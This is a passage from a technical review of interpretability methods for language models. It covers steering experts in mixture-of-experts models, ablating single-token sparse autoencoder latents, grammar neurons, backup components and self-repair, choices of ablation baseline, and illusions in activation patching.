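In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) worked with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much larger model with an ordinary router. They identified experts much as one would for a token-type label, by finding the expert in each layer that most often ranked first on words for a concept, such as "prayer" and "scripture" for religion. They added a fixed bonus to that expert's router score in layers 16 to 31 so that the router would select it. To make sure that the experts weren't just repeating the words used to choose them, they chose the experts with Chinese words and measured the probability of English ones.

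On 60 neutral prompts, forcing the religion experts made religious words 7.1 times as likely as forcing random experts did, though the probability of religious words was still under 1%. This comparison is much fairer than the one in the blocking experiment, because the bonus makes the random experts active too. The effect was also 3.7 times as large as with experts matched for frequency of use, and 6.6 times as large as with experts matched for the size of their output.

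Of the nine concepts, religion and money showed strong effects, law showed a weak one, and medicine, food, travel, nature, emotion and time showed no reliable effect. Forcing the "nature" experts raised the probability of religious words and lowered that of nature words, the opposite of what one would expect from a label based on the tokens most associated with those experts.

The bonus also raised the target expert's routing weight to about 0.96, while the top-ranked expert usually has a weight of about 0.42. At a nominal weight of 0.42, the religion experts still made religious words 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. In this model, the religion label predicts what the experts can promote. But forcing experts into use can't show whether the model depends on them when it produces religious words without intervention.

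Forcing tokens onto the experts for a concept hardly affected the text the model went on to write, but forcing them onto the experts for a format did. A colon can introduce a type in Python code or separate hours from minutes, and the model uses different experts for the two in most layers. Forcing a colon in code onto the clock-time experts raised the share of digits in the output from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for random experts. Part of this increase comes from the text itself, since one digit makes another more likely. Forcing the experts for only the first generated token raised the share to 21%. The label "colon expert" would not distinguish the two sets of experts, because the token is the same in both cases.

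### Latents for a single token

SAE latents offer a simpler case. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that appear to stand for one word and its variants. To remove a latent with activation f and output vector w, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream a, and then measured the change in the logit of the latent's own token t:

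a′ = a − f w
Δlogit = logit of t after removal − logit of t before removal

The test measured how much removing a single-token latent changed its token's logit, averaged over the positions where the latent was active. The controls were randomly chosen latents with similar average activations, which were removed to measure their effect on the same token's logit. The test was run on every layer that each set of SAEs covered, in five models, giving 208 layer conditions in total. In 178 of these, removing single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls.

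The table gives results for each combination of model and SAE family (a set of SAEs trained by one method). "Rank kept" is the share of latents whose token stayed within twice its previous rank after the latent was removed. Ranks come from projecting the stream, at the layer where the latent was removed, onto the vocabulary.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Rank kept |
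|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

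The direction of the effect is more impressive than its size. If other logits stay the same, a change of −0.0024 in a token's logit lowers its odds by about 0.24%. Removing the median latent in Llama-3.1-8B lowers them by 31%. Averages are larger than medians because a minority of latents have strong effects. The controls had a median effect of almost zero, which makes even a tiny drop significant, but they may be a weak comparison. Removing a latent that writes in a direction unrelated to "school" is unlikely to change the logit of "school" much, and removing one that isn't active at a position changes nothing there.

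The effect of removal varied with depth, but the pattern differed between models. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the average drop rose from 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last, while early removals disrupted subsequent layers more than late ones did. Cho and colleagues conclude that early latents pass information on and late ones shape the output directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the average drop was largest in layer 1, at 1.83, and only 0.11 in layer 30.

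Latents with the same label could also have quite different effects depending on the SAE family, even within one model. For example, both families on Gemma-2-2B have a latent for the token "al", as in "et al.", in layer 22. Removing it lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. Across 627 pairs of latents matched by token in two Gemma models, removing the BatchTopK latent generally did more damage. A controlled comparison suggests that the families' different activation functions aren't the reason. With the same model, layer and number of latents, removing latents did more damage with GemmaScope's function than with TopK. Cho and colleagues therefore suspect other aspects of training.

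### Does the selection explain the result?

For the removal experiments, Cho and colleagues chose latents by their output vectors. A latent qualified if its output vector had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one token's embedding, and if the gap between that similarity and the next-highest was larger than for 99% of the latents in its layer. This selection method raises two problems.

The method doesn't check when a latent is active. Among latents that Cho and colleagues selected by activity, output vectors tended to match the token, with an average cosine of 0.67. But selection by activity found almost no single-token latents in the LlamaScope SAEs. Cho and colleagues report that each of 2,872 LlamaScope latents selected by output vector was active on its token at least once in 4,096 passages. These latents could also be active on many other tokens, so for LlamaScope the results support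 a label for what a latent writes more than a token-type label in the usual sense.

The other problem is that the selection could produce the result by geometry alone. Gemma models use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, so subtracting a vector that points towards a token's embedding tends to lower that token's logit directly, whether or not the latent has any special role.

Cho and colleagues looked for controls that were as closely aligned with the token as single-token latents but didn't qualify as single-token latents themselves, and found few. A typical GemmaScope latent had at most two candidates with a cosine within 0.02 of its own, and LlamaScope latents typically had none. The study therefore used the five nearest latents, whose cosines typically differed by 0.18 in GemmaScope and 0.51 in LlamaScope. Removing single-token latents still did significantly more damage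 than removing these controls in eight of nine layers.

The Llama results don't settle whether geometry alone explains the damage. In layer 1, removing the controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token latents, even though the controls were much less well aligned. Closer matches might have removed the remaining difference. Gemma-2-2B provides better evidence. Its 315 closely matched controls had a median effect of almost zero, compared with −0.0032 for 590 single-token latents, although many of those latents probably had no close match. Among the controls, alignment also had almost no correlation with damage, so geometry is unlikely to be the whole explanation in Gemma.

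Even with a perfect control, the token's own logit would be a narrow measure of a latent's role. The logits at a position are scores for the next token, and the latent is usually active where its own token has just occurred. For a "school" latent, the experiment therefore mostly measures whether the model becomes less likely to write "school" twice in a row. Most token detectors in OPT lower the logit of their own token. Removing a "school" latent that did the same would raise the logit of "school", which the one-sided test would count as no effect.

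A fall in the logit shows that the latent carries information about its token and that this information reaches the output. Most token-type labels have less evidence behind them. To find out what the model uses the information for, researchers would also have to measure changes in the probabilities of other tokens or in the loss on the actual next word.

### Grammar neurons and the choice of control

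Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) report a large effect in a labelled group of neurons in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 incomplete sentences in which the next word was predictably a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and looked for neurons linked to each category. Their labels therefore describe the word the model is about to predict, not the token on which the neuron is active.

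They first estimated how much each neuron contributed to the prediction by integrated gradients. This method raises a neuron's activation f from zero to its actual value in steps, here m = 10, and adds up its estimated influence on the probability P of the predicted category:

score = (f / m) × Σ (from k = 1 to m) ∂P(k f / m) / ∂f

In each layer, they kept the top 5% of neurons for each sentence, and then the 100 that appeared most often for each category. Finally, they used a chi-squared test to remove neurons that appeared at about the same rate per sentence in every category. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

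Saki Norouzi and colleagues disabled all of these neurons at once and counted how often the model's predicted word changed grammatical category, using 200 test sentences for each. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.

| Neurons disabled | Adjective expected | Verb expected | Adverb expected | Noun expected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar neurons | 59.2% | 46.3% | 37.0% | 22.3% | 41.2% |
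| Random neurons | 4.1% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The chosen neurons clearly matter more than the random ones, but the two groups were matched only in number and layer. The researchers chose the 5,228 neurons partly for their large contributions to the output, while most random neurons contribute very little. Disabling thousands of influential neurons could damage predictions of every kind, and a badly damaged model would often predict a next word from a different category even if none of those neurons were involved in grammar.

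Of the 6,623 neurons that passed the test of influence, 1,395 failed the chi-squared test of grammatical preference and would have made a better control. Disabling these neurons and, separately, an equally large sample of the grammar neurons would show how much of the effect comes from grammar. The experiment also disabled the neurons for all four categories together. If the label "verb neuron" is accurate, disabling only the verb neurons should affect verbs more than nouns, but this remains untested.

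Zhou and colleagues found an even larger effect with the neurons inside experts. In six mixture-of-experts models, they set to zero the 10% of neurons that contributed most on a given kind of text. Removing the top neurons for code cut scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in every model. Removing either of two sets for mathematics cut scores on a test of school-level word problems to about 1% or less. Removing the same number of unimportant neurons changed these scores by less than five points. The highly ranked neurons are therefore necessary for these tasks, but a comparison with unimportant neurons cannot show that their role is specific to code or mathematics. That would require evidence that removing a set lowers scores in its own domain more than in other domains, or more than removing equally important neurons from another domain does.

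*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) used a control of this kind for experts and factual questions. It compared removing the experts chosen for a question, experts chosen by the same procedure for a different question, and random experts. Removing experts chosen for a different question was only 2–3% more likely to make the model fail than removing random ones. Removing those chosen for the question itself exceeded both baselines by more than 40% in GLM-4.5-Air and by about 30% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The same procedure chose the experts for both questions, so the difference can't come merely from choosing experts that are important in general. The equivalent test for grammar neurons would be to disable the verb neurons in sentences that call for a noun.

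## How can an ablation mislead?

An ablation can support a causal claim that a count of activity cannot, but it can also mislead in two ways. Removing a component that the model relies on may change nothing, because another component does the same thing. Removing a component can also cause damage unrelated to its label.

### Two copies of one neuron

Suppose that neurons C and D each add 1 to the same direction of the residual stream at every comma. A later neuron reads that direction, but its output stops growing once its input reaches 1.

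| Neurons removed | Input to the later neuron | Output of the later neuron | Rise in loss at commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Someone who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters at commas. This result depends on both the duplication and the ceiling on the later neuron's output. If that output kept growing with the neuron's input, removing C would halve the output and probably do visible damage.

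Cumulative ablation can detect such pairs because it removes components one after another without restoring them. Here the first removal has no effect and the second raises the loss by 0.3, whichever neuron goes first. This shows that the pair matters, but not how to divide the 0.3 between C and D. Each removal also takes the network further from its normal state, so damage late in the sequence may come from general disruption rather than the loss of the specific components removed. Removing the same number of matched controls helps to distinguish these two causes.

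Amjad and colleagues chose cumulative ablation because they expected redundancy, and they found a lot of it. In one 500-neuron layer of a CIFAR-10 network, 100 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 before the network could no longer classify images.

Attention heads can show the same pattern. In *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images. They scored the heads in its image encoder by how much more attention each gave to objects than to background. Replacing the eight highest-scoring heads with their average output lowered the model's average result over 23 tasks by 1.25 points, and replacing the eight lowest-scoring heads lowered it by 1.07. When they removed "all 16 core-layer heads" together, results on three vision tasks fell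 by 13 to 17 points.

These figures aren't fully comparable, since the small losses are averages over 23 tasks and the large ones come from three. He and colleagues conclude that the heads' pattern of specialisation is indispensable as a whole. But removing that many heads at once would probably harm vision no matter what they specialised in.

### Backups and counterweights

C and D do the same work all the time. Other components change their output when a researcher removes an earlier one. In 2022, researchers reported such backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training method that disables random units. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout.

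One study used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit of the model's preferred token. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more to that logit. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the logit, also lowered it less.

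Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary training text and measured

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect on it

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair has been found in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Some of the repair came from normalisation alone.

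In a well-studied task, GPT-2 Small is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". Three heads copy that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the 2.57 logit margin between the two names by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

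To find backups, Gong and colleagues compare a head's importance before and after removing the main heads:

score = effect of removing the head once the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

This score separated the eight backups from other heads with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The area fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups were not just responding to damage in general. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on standard single-component measurements of the intact model.

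Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components don't switch on at all. In their account, a later component opposes the signal all along, and removing the signal removes the opposition too. An invented example shows why this matters for interpreting an ablation. In both rows, a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2:

| Later component | Logit with the head | Logit without the head |
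|---|---|---|
| Backup that switches on | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Counterweight | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5, but ablating it shows an effect of only 0.2. If a backup component supplies the missing 0.3 once the head is removed, the head normally contributes 0.5 and the ablation understates this. If instead a counterweight responds to the head by cancelling 0.3 of its effect, the head's net contribution is 0.2, so the ablation is right and the direct effect overstates it.

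Weakening the signal gradually can distinguish a counterweight from a backup, because a counterweight should respond in proportion to the signal, while a backup should stay inactive until the signal is weak enough. Ahmad and colleagues did this in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Of 81 directions that these neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of its range.

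They conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, which is a lot to infer from one true-or-false task and a test on the GPT-2 names. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve earlier text were removed one by one, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it.

### What should replace the output?

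Zeroing a component removes everything it writes, including any part that is the same on every token. Suppose a component adds 2.2 to the logit of the correct next token after commas and 2.0 after all other tokens. Commas make up 5% of the text, so its average output is 2.01. If the model normally gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the three common kinds of ablation have these effects:

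| Replacement | Rise in loss at commas | Rise in loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.61 | 1.43 |
| Mean output | 0.10 | −0.005 |
| Output at a random token, averaged over draws | 0.10 | −0.005 |

Zeroing the component causes severe damage at commas, but most of that damage comes from losing a constant, which a fixed bias could supply equally well. The information about commas contributes only about 0.10. Someone who looked only at commas might therefore mistake the damage for evidence that the comma label is right.

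*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains the difference by noting that mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the reference text and keep what is constant. The result therefore depends on the choice of reference text. If researchers average the component's output over commas only, the replacement value is 2.2 and the ablation changes nothing at commas.

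Ahmad and colleagues put all these replacements on one scale. For a component with output a in one context and a′ in a contrasting one, replacing a with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

A dose of 1 leaves the component's output unchanged, a dose of 0 puts it halfway between its values in the two contexts, and a dose of −1 swaps it for its value in the other context. For the invented component at a comma, replacing the output with its mean gives a dose of −0.9, which is close to a full swap. Replacing the output with zero gives a dose of −21, far outside the values that normally occur in the model.

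In image networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean activation. One possible reason is that a unit that is usually off may rarely produce its mean activation. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) therefore tries a neuron's most common value instead.

Optimal ablation (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024) replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. Any remaining damage must come from losing the way the output varies with the input, which is what a token-type label describes. A simpler precaution is to repeat the experiment with a different replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, reruns its main zero-ablation tests with mean ablation.

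### Can a patch create the pathway it finds?

Patching replaces a model's activity on one input with its activity on another. If the output changes to match the second input, researchers often conclude that the patched part carries the relevant information. They can also patch a single direction v and leave the rest of the activation h alone:

patched h = h + [(h′ − h) · v] v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead. Its toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so only h₃ carries the signal.

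Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works as well as one along h₃, although neither h₁ nor h₂ normally contributes to the output. The difference in h₁ sets the size of the patch, and the patch activates h₂.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. They searched for directions that represent which name comes first and measured how much of the logit difference between the names each patch removed. A value above 100% means the patch reversed the model's preference on average.

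| Patch | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Without the disconnected part of the direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, the disconnected part of the direction cannot affect the layer's output. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is what the three name-copying heads don't read. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward direction activates a dormant pathway, while the model does use the residual-stream direction.

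Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, apply the test in the second row to the toy network's h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider legitimate. It splits into two parts:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part has no effect on the output, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with the second part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. The test would therefore reject h₃ too. Wu and colleagues argue that activity ordinarily varies along directions that later layers only partly use, and that this doesn't make a direction illusory.

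They also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak, because the feed-forward patch changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

The reply shows that a direction isn't discredited just because it loses most of its effect in this test. But a successful patch still doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the direction. Makelov and colleagues had other evidence against the feed-forward direction. Patching the whole layer didn't have the same effect, and they could find an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. They accept that two directions in the layer might carry the information and cancel each other out, and that there is no agreed definition of the true explanation. They recommend patching the residual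 stream, where no earlier component at the same token can bypass the patch.

### Necessary, sufficient or in use

These cases involve three separate claims. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it alone destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers remove its alternatives. It is in ordinary use if its output contributes to the behaviour in the unmodified model. The three can come apart:

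| Component | Necessary | Sufficient | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron C, with its duplicate D | no | yes | yes |
| Fully dormant backup | no | yes | no |
| One of two neurons that work only as a pair | yes | no | yes |

Amjad and colleagues give an example of the last kind. Two neurons each take the value 0 or 1, and the correct class depends on whether the values differ. Neither neuron alone carries any information about the class, so a search for selective neurons would miss both, even though the network needs both to classify correctly.

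A single ablation tests whether a component is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers keep the component and remove its alternatives. In another layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 70 neurons were jointly necessary and sufficient. Removing them stopped the network from classifying images, while removing all the others had almost no effect. To establish that a model ordinarily uses a component, researchers need to trace the component's contribution in the unmodified model.

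### Sparing other tokens

Even a well-designed ablation doesn't support a comma label if it does as much damage elsewhere. Suppose that removing two experts from the same layer gives these results:

| Expert removed | Rise in loss at commas | Rise in loss at full stops |
|---|---|---|
| Comma expert | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Full-stop expert | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Greater sensitivity to any disturbance in predictions at commas could also explain the first row on its own. If the damage were just an expert's general importance multiplied by a category's sensitivity, the ratio between the columns would be the same in both rows. It is 15 in the first row and 0.04 in the second, so a difference in sensitivity can't explain both. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with different brain injuries.

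An unaffected category counts as evidence only if its score had room to fall. When He and colleagues removed all 16 heads, the model's score on MMMU, a test of exam questions with images, rose by 0.1 point from 29.1%. Most of the questions are multiple choice, often with four options, so guessing would do nearly as well. He and colleagues instead attribute the lack of a drop to the test's reliance on reasoning.

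Averages can also hide a double dissociation. One group of eight heads could have mattered more for recognising objects and the other for reading whole scenes, so the similar average losses of 1.25 and 1.07 points do not show that the groups were interchangeable. Scores for each task would show whether the groups differed in this way.

A backup can also create a false dissociation. If an expert labeled "comma" serves both commas and full stops but has a backup only at full stops, removing it will do damage only at commas. Repeating the test with likely backups also removed would check for this. The comparison categories should also be close to the label. An expert that marks the ends of clauses could pass as a comma expert in a test against nouns and verbs, and perhaps even against full stops, but removing it should also do damage at semicolons.
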